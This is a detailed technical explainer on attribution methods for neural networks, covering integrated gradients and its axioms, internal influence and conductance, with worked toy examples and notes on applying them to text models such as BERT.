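# Conductance and internal influence: scoring the hidden units of deep networks, and their use as baselines for text models

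## Background: gradients, baseline inputs and integrated gradients

Conductance and internal influence, both from 2018, measure how much a single unit inside a neural network matters to one of the network's predictions. Like integrated gradients, a 2017 method that scores the network's inputs, they average gradients (rates of change) over a range of inputs.

A neural network computes in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the vectors that stand for words. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the last layer gives a result, such as a score for "dog". The numbers in between are the values of the hidden units. A hidden unit may be a neuron's activation, or one coordinate of the vector that a language model computes for a token (a word or a piece of one). Attribution means dividing the output, or a change in the output, among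 the inputs or the hidden units. Each gets a number, which is positive if it pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. These numbers apply to only one prediction, because a unit that responds to fur may determine the score for one photograph and not affect the score for another.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, y1 and y2, and one output, F:

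y1 = x1 + x2,  y2 = −x2/2,  F = y1² + 3·y2

At the input (1, 1) the hidden units are y1 = 2 and y2 = −0.5, so F = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. At (0, 0) the hidden units and F are all zero. Attribution to the inputs means splitting that 2.5 between x1 and x2.

### Activations, gradients and ablation

A hidden unit's output value, or activation, is an unreliable measure of its importance, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) explain in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, the paper that introduced conductance. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through, so their activations are never negative. But such a unit can lower the prediction if the weights after it are negative, and its activation doesn't show this. A unit can also have a large activation and no effect on the prediction, if its outgoing weights are all zero.

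The gradient does take account of what happens downstream, because it is the rate at which the output changes as one input or unit changes, with the others held still. In the example network ∂F/∂x1 = 2(x1 + x2) and ∂F/∂x2 = 2(x1 + x2) − 1.5, which at (1, 1) come to 4 and 2.5. People often multiply the gradient by the input's value, by analogy with a linear model, where coefficient times value is the contribution. Here both inputs are 1, so the scores stay at 4 and 2.5, which sum to 6.5, while the output is 2.5. The sum is too large because F curves. Multiplying by the input assumes that the slope at (1, 1) holds all the way from (0, 0), but F is less steep everywhere else on that path.

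The gradient can also err in the other direction, through saturation. A function saturates when it goes flat, so that a small further change in the input makes no difference to the output, even though the input brought the output to its current value. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a network doubles its input, y = 2x, and then caps the result at 1, z = min(y, 1). (Their paper prints max in place of min, but with max the function would not be flat at the input they choose.) At x = 1, the unit y is 2, which is above the cap. The gradient of z with respect to y is therefore zero, and so is the gradient times the activation, even though x raised z from 0 to 1 entirely through y.

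Ablation is a cruder method that doesn't use gradients. It replaces a unit's value with a fixed one, such as zero, and measures how the output changes. Setting y2 to zero in the example network raises F from 2.5 to 4, so y2 was lowering the output by 1.5. To ablate an image filter, Dhamdhere and colleagues set its bias to minus infinity, while Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set its output to zero directly.

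Ablation is easy to understand and often serves as a check on other scores, but it double-counts when inputs work together. For example, setting x1 to zero lowers F by 3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1.5, so the drops sum to 4.5, although the total to attribute is only 2.5. Ablation can also give the network an input unlike any in its training data, and the output may then drop merely because the input is strange.

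### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got round saturation by taking the gradient at many points instead of one. The user first picks a baseline input x', meaning an input that carries no information, such as an all-black image. A straight line then runs from x' to the real input x. Its points are x' + α(x − x'), with α going from 0 to 1. The score of input i is the average gradient along this line, multiplied by how far that input moved:

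IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

In the capped network, the gradient of z with respect to x is 2 while x is below 0.5 and zero after that. The average gradient is 1 and x moved by 1, so x gets a score of 1 × 1 = 1, which is the whole rise in z.

In the example network, with baseline input (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). The gradients along it are 4α for x1 and 4α − 1.5 for x2. Each input changes by 1, so the scores are the averages of these gradients, 2 and 0.5 respectively. They sum to 2.5. The difference of 1.5 comes entirely from y2, which depends on x2 alone.

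Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They also recommend checking that the scores sum to roughly the right total, which is useful even for toy cases. Their formula samples the far end of each step. With 20 steps on the example network, it gives scores of 2.1 and 0.6, and their total is 8 per cent too high. Sampling the middle of each step gives exactly 2 and 0.5.

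The same integral can be carried to hidden units, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did a year later.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a claim by Edin and colleagues that gradient methods fail on language models largely because the attention softmax, which turns attention scores into weights summing to one, saturates easily. Averaging gradients along a path may not fully solve this. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that integrated gradients also under-score some tokens when the path runs through nearly flat regions or misses the region where the output really changes. This seems right, but the exact scores must still sum to the whole change in the output, so a badly placed path can move credit between tokens without changing the total.

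### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on attribution use the word "baseline" in two unrelated senses. It can mean the baseline input, the x' from which the path starts, or a baseline method, an existing method against which researchers compare a new one. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on scoring tokens in language models, uses the second sense when it takes gradient times input as a baseline in its evaluations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the first when they call integrated gradients a "state of the art baseline attribution method", meaning that it needs a baseline input. Both senses can easily appear in one sentence, since integrated gradients is a common baseline method and also has a baseline input.

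An input that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, because the factor x_i − x'_i is zero. With a black image as the baseline x', black pixels therefore always score zero, even when they form the object in the picture, such as a blackbird. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. For text, they use the all-zero embedding.

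### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. They used axioms because they could not find an experiment that showed whether a wrong-looking score came from a flaw in the method or from the network really relying on something odd. In the table, A_i(x, x', F) is the score that a method gives to input i.

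| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline input. | Σ_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) − F(x') |
| Sensitivity (a) | If x and x' differ in one input only, and the outputs differ, that input gets a nonzero score. | x_j = x'_j for all j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x') ⇒ A_i(x, x', F) ≠ 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input on which F does not depend gets zero. | ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere ⇒ A_i(x, x', F) = 0 |
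| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. | F(x) = G(x) for all x ⇒ A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G) |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores. | A(x, x', aF + bG) = a·A(x, x', F) + b·A(x, x', G) |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes F, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x', they get equal scores. | F symmetric in x_i and x_j, x_i = x_j, x'_i = x'_j ⇒ A_i = A_j |

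Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, F changes with α at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x'_i)·∂F/∂x_i, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x'). Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, because if x and x' differ in only one input, every other input scores zero and that one receives the whole difference in F. The gradient at a single point fails sensitivity (a), as the capped network shows.

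DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not satisfy implementation invariance. Both pass scores back through the network layer by layer, using finite differences in place of gradients, and finite differences do not obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that compute the same function but that each method scores differently.

The gradients of networks with ReLU units do not exist at the kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the assumptions in the 2017 proof of completeness were too weak. For example, the partial derivatives of F = max(x1, x2) do not exist at any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integral along that line is undefined. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists at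 almost every point of the path. A path that runs along a kink is unlikely in practice.

### Which axioms single it out

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms, but neither of the two steps in its argument is correct as stated.

Path methods allow routes from x' to x other than the straight line. In the example network, moving x1 from 0 to 1 first and then x2 gives scores of 1 and 1.5. Moving x2 first gives 3 and −0.5. Both pairs sum to 2.5. Sundararajan and colleagues applied a theorem by Friedman (2004) on cost sharing and concluded that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. But in cost sharing, extra demand never lowers the total cost and no share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does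 not carry over to networks, because paths that double back on themselves also satisfy all four axioms and Friedman's theorem does not cover them.

They fixed this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if F never falls on the way from x' to x. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods, whose paths move each input in only one direction.

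Those averages include the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real values. On the example network, the two orders above average to 2 and 0.5, the same as integrated gradients. The two methods can also give different answers. For F = min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline input (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger objection was to the amount of computation the Shapley value needs, since n inputs have n! orders.

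The second step was the claim that, among path methods, only the one using a straight line preserves symmetry. However, the symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs are equal at both the start and the end of the path, so a rule could use a straight path in those cases and a curved path in all others. Lerma and Lucas gave such a rule. They called it artificial and saw no reason to use it, but it still disproves the uniqueness claim.

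Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Among monotone path methods, symmetry and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores. Any path can then be rescaled to run from all zeros to all ones without affecting the scores. On the rescaled path, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry requires a straight line.

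Within the much wider class of all methods that score inputs relative to a baseline input, they offer three sets:

- Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality (if F depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline input is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs' values).
- Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity (if F never responds more steeply to one input than G does to another, the first input's score per unit of movement is no larger than the second's). ReLU networks require non-decreasing positivity as well, or a version of monotonicity that copes with kinks.
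- A rule for products of powers, plus a continuity condition. With a baseline input of zero, the rule splits x1¹⁰⁰·x2 between its two inputs in the ratio 100 to 1. This result covers only smooth (analytic) functions.

How much this settles depends on whether the reader finds the extra axioms compelling. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for dividing a bill than for explaining a network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that the method still rests on assumptions. They overstate this when they write that every characterisation fixes the path in advance, since the last three characterisations do not.

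None of this settles which baseline input to use. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that once the path is fixed, a few axioms determine the formula for dividing credit along it, so the remaining choices are where the path starts and how it runs. In the example network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 2 and 0.5 to 0 and 1.5. Both pairs are complete because each adds up to the rise in output from its baseline, which is 2.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

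## Internal influence: the average gradient at a hidden unit

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the points of a path, but one can average a gradient over any set of inputs, such as all the photographs of cats in a dataset. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) built a measure on this idea in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They call it distributional influence, or internal influence when it scores hidden units. The user chooses where to cut the network, which number to explain and which inputs to average over.

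### The definition

The cut, or slice, splits the network into two functions. The lower part, h, turns the input x into the values z of the hidden units at some layer. The upper part, g, turns those values into the number that the user wants to explain, which is the quantity of interest, f. So f(x) = g(h(x)). The distribution of interest, P, gives a weight to each input. The influence of hidden unit j is

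χ_j(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂z_j at h(x)) · P(x) dx

To compute the internal influence of unit j, one runs each input through h and finds the rate at which g changes as unit j changes from its current value. The other units in the layer stay fixed, even if they would normally rise and fall with unit j. The score is the average of these rates over the inputs, weighted by P. One backward pass through g gives the gradients for every unit in the layer, so scoring a whole layer takes no more computation than scoring one unit.

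If we cut the example network at y1 and y2, the upper part is g = y1² + 3·y2, with derivatives ∂g/∂y1 = 2·y1 and ∂g/∂y2 = 3. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the inputs are (α, α), so y1 = 2α and ∂g/∂y1 = 4α. The average of 4α as α goes from 0 to 1 is 2, so the internal influence of y1 is 2. The internal influence of y2 is 3, because ∂g/∂y2 is constant.

These numbers are rates, so an influence of 3 means that raising y2 by 0.01 raises F by 0.03. The influences add up to 5 while the output is 2.5, and Dhamdhere and colleagues object to internal influence partly for this reason.

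### The distribution of interest

The same unit can have quite different influences under different distributions:

| Distribution of interest | Influence of y1 | Influence of y2 |
|---|---|---|
| The single input (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), with equal weights | 5 | 3 |
| The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

Only y1's score changes, because F curves in y1 and is linear in y2.

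If the distribution puts all its weight on one input, the influence is the gradient at that input. It then explains one prediction and has the same saturation problem as any gradient at a single point. In the capped network, where z = min(y, 1) and y = 2x, the unit y has zero influence at x = 1. If the gradient is instead averaged over the path from x = 0 to x = 1, the influence of y is 0.5, because the gradient of z with respect to y is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.

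A distribution over all the images of a class identifies the units the network relies on to recognise that class in general, which Leino and colleagues call the "essence" of the class. Averaging over the whole dataset finds the units that matter for the chosen output across all kinds of image. *Distributions of Interest*, a documentation page for the explanation library TruLens, describes another option, a distribution of noisy copies of one input. SmoothGrad, an older method for scoring inputs, uses this one.

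For the path between a baseline input x' and the real input x, with equal weight on every point, the formula becomes

χ_j = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂z_j at h(x' + α(x − x'))) dα

Leino and colleagues equated this choice of distribution with integrated gradients in a preprint. In the published version, they say only that the result is similar, which is right, because integrated gradients also multiplies by the distance x_i − x'_i. The path between inputs is a straight line, but the hidden units' values don't generally follow one. They do in the example network, but only because y1 and y2 are linear in x1 and x2.

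Much of the later literature uses "internal influence" to mean this path version. Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote the measure this way when they compared it with conductance. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), which applies distributional influence to a language model, defines it for any distribution but uses the path throughout. In Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, the InternalInfluence function computes only the path version.

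### The quantity of interest

To find out why a network chose one class over another, Leino and colleagues use a comparative quantity of interest, which is the score for one class minus the score for the other. Explaining only the predicted class's score, which is the obvious choice, may highlight features that don't distinguish that class from others, such as the wheels of a sports car.

Differentiation is linear, so a unit's influence on the difference between two class scores is its influence on the first score minus its influence on the second. Suppose a wheel unit has an influence of 0.8 on both "sports car" and "convertible", while a roof unit has influences of 0.3 and −0.2, respectively. The wheel unit ranks first for the "sports car" score alone, but its influence on the difference is zero, while the roof unit's is 0.5.

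Leino and colleagues tried this on VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They took photographs labelled "sports car" and scored the units of a middle layer by their influence on the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. They then displayed the part of each photograph that the most influential unit responded to. That part usually included the top of the car, which makes sense because a convertible's roof folds away. But they judged the result by eye on a handful of photographs, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

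The same technique works for words. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* examines why the model would fill in a sentence's missing verb with "is" rather than "are".

The quantity of interest can also be the score of whichever token the model ranks highest, regardless of the labelled answer. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this score when it extends integrated gradients to single neurons. A neuron that pushes the model towards a confident mistake can therefore get a high attribution score, which is useful if the aim is to find and remove such neurons.

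### Three axioms for inputs

Leino and colleagues justify their measure with axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, but they use different axioms. They begin with the simpler case of scoring inputs, where χ_i(f, P) is the influence of input i.

- Linear agreement: in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient. If f = 5·x1 + 2·x2, the influences are 5 and 2 under every distribution.
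- Distributional marginality: only gradients at inputs in the distribution count. If two functions have the same gradient with respect to x_i at all of those inputs (strictly, with probability 1), then x_i has the same influence on both.
- Distribution linearity: the influence under a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences. If 70 per cent of the images come from daytime and 30 per cent from night, a pixel's influence is 0.7 times its daytime influence plus 0.3 times its night-time influence.

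Only one measure satisfies all three, and it is the average gradient:

χ_i(f, P) = ∫ (∂f/∂x_i at x) · P(x) dx

The proof first handles a single point and then builds up to any distribution:

1. Pick any function f and any point a, and let P_a be the distribution with all its weight on a. Write c for the gradient ∂f/∂x_i at a.
2. Define a second function, f'(x) = c·x_i. It is linear with coefficient c, so by linear agreement the influence of x_i on f' is c.
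3. At a, both functions have the gradient c with respect to x_i, and P_a gives no weight to any other point. By distributional marginality, the influence of x_i on f under P_a is therefore also c.
4. Any distribution P is a mixture of single-point distributions, in which P_a has the weight P(a). By distribution linearity, the influence under P is the average of the gradients at all the points a, with those weights.

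For x1 in the example network at (1, 1), the gradient c is 4, so the linear function is 4·x1 and the influence is 4. On the path from (0, 0), the influence is 2. This equals the integrated gradients score only because x1 changes by 1.

Linear agreement fixes the answer for linear functions, and the other two axioms extend that answer to everything else. It also rules out integrated gradients, which gives an input with coefficient c_i the score c_i·(x_i − x'_i). Someone who wants to know how much an input contributed, rather than how strongly the output responds to it, will reject this axiom and has no reason to accept the theorem. Leino and colleagues accept that these are different questions, which they call attribution and influence respectively, and suspect that both are useful.

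Software can obscure this difference. TruLens' *Attribution Methods* describes a class named InternalInfluence, in which the user sets the slice, the quantity and the distribution, as in the 2018 paper. But by default the class multiplies the average gradient by the unit's activation, to turn influence into attribution. In the example network, the activations at (1, 1) are 2 and −0.5, so multiplying by them would change the path scores from 2 and 3 to 4 and −1.5. The user has to turn the multiplication off to get the average gradient alone.

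Distributional marginality allows averaging over any distribution P, but the reason for the axiom favours averaging over real inputs. Leino and colleagues adapted it from a principle in cooperative game theory that requires two functions to have matching scores only if their gradients are equal everywhere. They compare gradients only on inputs in the distribution, because a network behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. They also criticise integrated gradients because its axioms don't restrict it to realistic inputs, but the path version of their own measure has the same problem, even though it satisfies distributional marginality. The points between a black image and a photograph are darkened photographs, and the points between two word vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

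### Two more axioms for hidden units

To extend the result to hidden units, Leino and colleagues add two axioms about the structure of the network.

Slice invariance means that a unit's influence does not depend on where else the user cuts the network. Cutting the example network at (x1, x2, y2) instead of (y1, y2) makes the upper part (x1 + x2)² + 3·y2. With either cut, y2 has the same value and changing it has the same effect on the output, so its influence must be the same, and it is 3 in both cases.

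Suppose a credit model takes a person's income, debt and debt-to-income ratio as inputs, with the ratio computed during preprocessing. The ratio follows from the other two inputs, so an engineer could drop it from the inputs and have a hidden unit compute it instead. That hidden unit must then have the same influence that the ratio had as an input.

With these axioms, the proof treats a hidden unit as if it were an extra input. For y1 in the example network, it goes as follows:

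1. Build a function that takes x1, x2 and y1 as three separate inputs and gives the same output as the original network when y1 = x1 + x2. Here it is y1² − 1.5·x2.
2. Because y1 is an input to this function, the theorem for inputs applies. The influence of y1 is the average of 2·y1, which on the path is 2.
3. In the real network, y1 always equals x1 + x2. By preprocessing, a hidden unit that computes x1 + x2 must have the same influence, 2.
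4. This hidden unit belongs to a cut at (x1, x2, y1), but changing y1 has the same effect on the output as with the original cut at (y1, y2). By slice invariance, its influence there is also 2.

The same steps work for any hidden unit in any differentiable network, and they give the formula at the start of this section.

Leino and colleagues state that their formula is the only measure that satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing. Read literally, this is false, because a measure that scores every input and every unit zero also satisfies both. The proof relies on the theorem for inputs, so it needs all five axioms, and it works when all five are assumed. The preprint's proof covered only slice invariance, and the published version added the rest.

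The theorems settle how to average once the user has chosen P and f, but they don't help with either choice.

### Removing units from VGG16

Axioms can't show whether a real network depends on the units with high scores. Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG16, using five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and the network's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units and comes after all the convolutional layers. They set the units to zero one after another, starting with the most influential, and recorded how quickly the score for the predicted class fell. For comparison, they removed input features in the order given by integrated gradients.

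They also ranked the units in two ways, by their influence on each individual image and by their average influence over the class. The class ranking did almost as well as the individual one for hidden units but much worse for pixels, as one would expect, since a pelican can appear anywhere in a photograph. The result for hidden units is good evidence that a late layer has units that matter consistently for a whole class.

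The score also fell faster when they removed hidden units than when they removed pixels. That comparison is less informative because both the scoring method and what is removed change. A unit just before the output layers summarises a large part of the image, so removing 1 per cent of such units may well matter more than removing 1 per cent of the pixels, however they are ranked. In the preprint, Leino and colleagues had run the same test on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with more mixed results. The score dropped faster at first with integrated gradients, but with internal influence the area under the curve was about 8 per cent lower and the score reached its lowest level four times sooner.

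### Class experts

A second experiment compares two ways of ranking the same 4,096 units. Leino and colleagues reasoned that if a few units are enough to recognise a class, a network that keeps only those units should still recognise it. They scored each unit by its influence on one class, averaged over images of that class. They then kept some of the units with the largest positive and largest negative influence and set the rest to zero. They tried many combinations of how many of each to keep and chose the one that worked best. They called the reduced network an expert if it recognised the class better than the original without more false alarms.

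The table gives the recall for each class, which is the share of its images that the network recognised. The last column is for the units with the highest average activation.

| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
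| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

On average, recall rose from .46 to .81 with units chosen by influence and to .57 with units chosen by activation. Precision, the share of the network's positive answers that were correct, was 1.0 in every case.

The experts were also small. For one class, Leino and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, across the whole range of sizes. The 32 units with the largest positive influence scored 0.84 on their own, compared with 0.69 for the full layer. The best combination, 512 positive and 512 negative units, scored 0.94. When they chose units by influence, they could match the original network with as few as 1 per cent of them, but they needed at least half when they chose by activation.

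The gain over the original network is less impressive than it looks. Many of the units that Leino and colleagues removed presumably support other classes, such as "albatross" or "white stork", so removing them would make the network answer "pelican" more often. This would normally lower precision, so a precision of exactly 1.0 throughout is surprising for a network that often confuses similar classes. Leino and colleagues don't report how many images of other classes they used. They also chose the sizes of the experts by their recall, whereas the original network had no such tuning.

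The comparison with activation is fairer, because both columns come from reduced networks. Influence does better in all five classes, by between .08 and .50, which supports the point that a unit can be very active without affecting the prediction. But activation is a weak method to compare against. It did better here than in the preprint, where every expert chosen by activation had a recall of zero. Those experts were probably too small, since activation-based experts with about 1 per cent of the units also recognised nothing in the published version. The experiment includes no other gradient-based ranking and no ranking by ablation, so it can't show that internal influence is the best way to choose units. It also averages over real images of a class, so it gives no direct evidence about the path version.

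In another of the preprint's experiments with experts, Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 1 (healthy) to 5. The only visible sign of grade 2 is a scatter of microaneurysms, tiny swellings in the blood vessels. The network recognised about 15 per cent of grade 2 images, and an expert recognised more. They then blurred all the images enough to hide the swellings and trained a second network. This network never classified an image as grade 2, and no selection of units that they tried made it do so.

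They took this as a sign that the units in the first expert had been detecting microaneurysms. That is plausible, but the second network had apparently learned nothing about grade 2, so any method of choosing units would probably have failed on it. The result shows that the first network needed fine detail to recognise grade 2, but it is weaker evidence that influence had found the right units.

Leino and others soon used experts to reduce bias amplification, in which a classifier predicts the more common class more often than it occurs in the data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) identifies weakly predictive features as a likely cause. It proposes ranking features by internal influence and keeping only the expert for the more common class, with a cut-off that reduces the bias as far as possible without lowering accuracy.

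## Conductance: the part of integrated gradients that passes through a unit

Internal influence gives each hidden unit a rate, and the rates in a layer don't generally add up to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted hidden-unit scores that do add up, as the integrated gradients scores of inputs do. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the integrated gradients scores that passes through a hidden unit.

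### Splitting the integral

Cut the network at a layer, as before, so that F(x) = g(h(x)), and write y_j for the value of hidden unit j. A small change in input x_i changes the hidden units, and each of those changes moves the output. The chain rule adds up these effects:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j)·(∂y_j/∂x_i)

As in internal influence, ∂F/∂y_j keeps the other units in the layer fixed. Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients splits the score of input i into one integral for each hidden unit. The integral for unit j is its conductance for input i:

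Cond_i^j(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j)·(∂y_j/∂x_i) dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x' + α(x − x'). Adding up over the inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

Cond^j(x) = Σ_i Cond_i^j(x)

In the example network, ∂F/∂y1 = 2·y1, which is 4α on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Raising either input by a small amount raises y1 by the same amount, so y1's conductance from each input is the average of 4α, which is 2. The other unit, y2 = −x2/2, does not depend on x1, so its conductance from x1 is 0. Its conductance from x2 is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5.

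| | Through y1 | Through y2 | Sum (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| From x2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum (total conductance) | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

So x2 raises the output by 2 through y1 and lowers it by 1.5 through y2.

### What the two forms are for

A unit's total conductance measures how important the unit is to a prediction, and the per-input form shows which inputs affect the prediction through it. Dhamdhere and colleagues used both on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They added up the conductances of the units in each filter, a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. For the filters with the highest totals, they used the per-input scores to brighten or darken each pixel of the photograph. One filter picked out glare in pictures of quite different objects, and another red areas.

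Dhamdhere and colleagues also examined a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, to find out whether it handles negation. In the sentence "this is not good", three filters had high conductance for the words "not good". In the 2019 version of the paper, they ran about 4,000 other inputs through the network and read the ones that gave these filters high conductance. They found negations and phrases that weaken a statement, along with some stray errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad". They concluded that the network has dedicated filters for negation. This is plausible, but the evidence is their own reading of the sentences.

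A unit's total conductance can hide the effects of individual inputs, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a hidden unit computes x1 − x2 and the output is 3 times its value. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the unit's conductance is 3 for x1 and −3 for x2, so its total is zero. This is correct as a share of the change in the output, because the output doesn't change. But both inputs act on the output entirely through this unit, and only the per-input conductances show this.

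Lundstrom and colleagues use a sum between the two forms. To find the units responsible for the integrated gradients scores in one region of an image, they add up each unit's conductance over the inputs in that region. They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, scoring the units of a convolutional layer for a box around the right-hand light. Setting the top 1 per cent of units to zero moved the integrated gradients scores from the right-hand light to the left-hand one and raised the network's confidence slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they chose the units by total conductance instead, the scores scattered over a broad area and confidence fell to 0.939. The region scores seem to have found units specific to one light, at least in this photograph.

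### Completeness, and when it fails

For a hidden layer, completeness means that the total conductances of its units sum to F(x) − F(x'). The proof adds up the table one row at a time:

1. Take one input i and add up its conductances through all the units j. Every term has the same factor, x_i − x'_i, and the sum can move inside the integral. There the chain rule turns Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j)·(∂y_j/∂x_i) back into ∂F/∂x_i, so the row sums to IG_i(x). (Lundstrom and colleagues print this sum as running over i, but it has to run over j.)
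2. Add up the rows. Integrated gradients is complete, so they sum to F(x) − F(x').

Adding up the table by columns must give the same total, and the column sums are the total conductances.

Every layer's scores therefore have the same sum, which is 2.5 in the example network. Dhamdhere and colleagues connect this to the layerwise conservation principle from work on layer-wise relevance propagation. Under this principle, no positive or negative evidence disappears between layers.

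The first step of the proof requires every route from the inputs to the output to pass through the chosen units. Otherwise, the chain-rule sum omits some of the ways x_i can affect the output, and it doesn't give the full derivative ∂F/∂x_i. If we choose only y1 in the example network, the total is 4 instead of 2.5, because one route from x2 goes through y2.

Each route must also pass through the chosen units only once. If we choose y1, y2 and the output, the sum is 5, because the output adds the whole 2.5 again. A full layer of a simple feed-forward network meets both requirements. Dhamdhere and colleagues claim completeness for "any single hidden layer", and in the 2019 version they write the network as g(h(x)), which assumes that no route bypasses the layer.

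In a language model such as BERT, it is easy to choose a set of units that misses some of the paths from input to output. Each layer has attention heads, which gather information from other tokens, and a skip connection, which copies a token's vector from the previous layer. The model then combines the copy with the output of the heads. Because information can take either route, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* treats the heads and the skip connections as separate nodes. If the chosen units are only the outputs of the attention heads, the sum leaves out everything that passes through the skip connection.

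An example with single numbers shows how large the gap can be. Let x be the input, s = x the copy in the skip connection, a = x² the attention output, and F = 3·(s + a). As x goes from 0 to 1, F goes from 0 to 6. The conductance of a is the average of 3 × 2α over α from 0 to 1, which is 3, so it misses half of the change in F. If the attention output is a = −x² instead, its conductance is −3, although F is 0 at both ends. In both cases the missing amount is 3, which is the conductance of s.

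One remedy is to add the skip connection to the chosen units. Another is to choose the vectors formed by combining the two. These must include the vectors of every token in the sentence, because attention at later layers can carry information from any token to the one where the model makes its prediction. Conductance through one token's vector at a middle layer is a good score for that vector, but it need not account for the whole change in the model's output.

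### Linearity and insensitivity

Conductance is linear in the upper part of the network. If g = a·g₁ + b·g₂, a unit's conductance for g is a times its conductance for g₁ plus b times its conductance for g₂. So, as with internal influence, a unit's conductance for the difference between two scores is its conductance for the first score minus its conductance for the second.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider an output that is a weighted sum of the hidden units, F = a·y1 + b·y2. Here ∂F/∂y1 is always a, so the conductance of y1 is its coefficient times its change, a·(y1(x) − y1(x')). They regard this as a sanity check, because it is the obvious answer for a linear network. Internal influence is also linear, but in this case it gives only the coefficients, a and b.

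The same reasoning works if the output is a sum of terms, each a curved function of a single unit. Each unit's conductance is then exactly the change in its own term. The example network, F = y1² + 3·y2, has this form, and its conductances of 4 and −1.5 are the values of the two terms at (1, 1).

There are also two insensitivity properties:

- If changing a hidden unit never changes the output, its conductance is zero, because ∂F/∂y is zero everywhere.
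- If changing the inputs never changes the hidden unit, its conductance is zero, because ∂y/∂x_i is zero for every input.

Internal influence has the first property but not the second. Suppose a unit always has the value 5 and the output includes 3 times that value. The unit's internal influence is 3 and its conductance is zero. Ablation gives a third result, since setting the unit to zero lowers the output by 15. Conductance excludes this 15 because the unit adds the same amount at the baseline input x', so it cancels in F(x) − F(x').

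### Total conductance as a path integral

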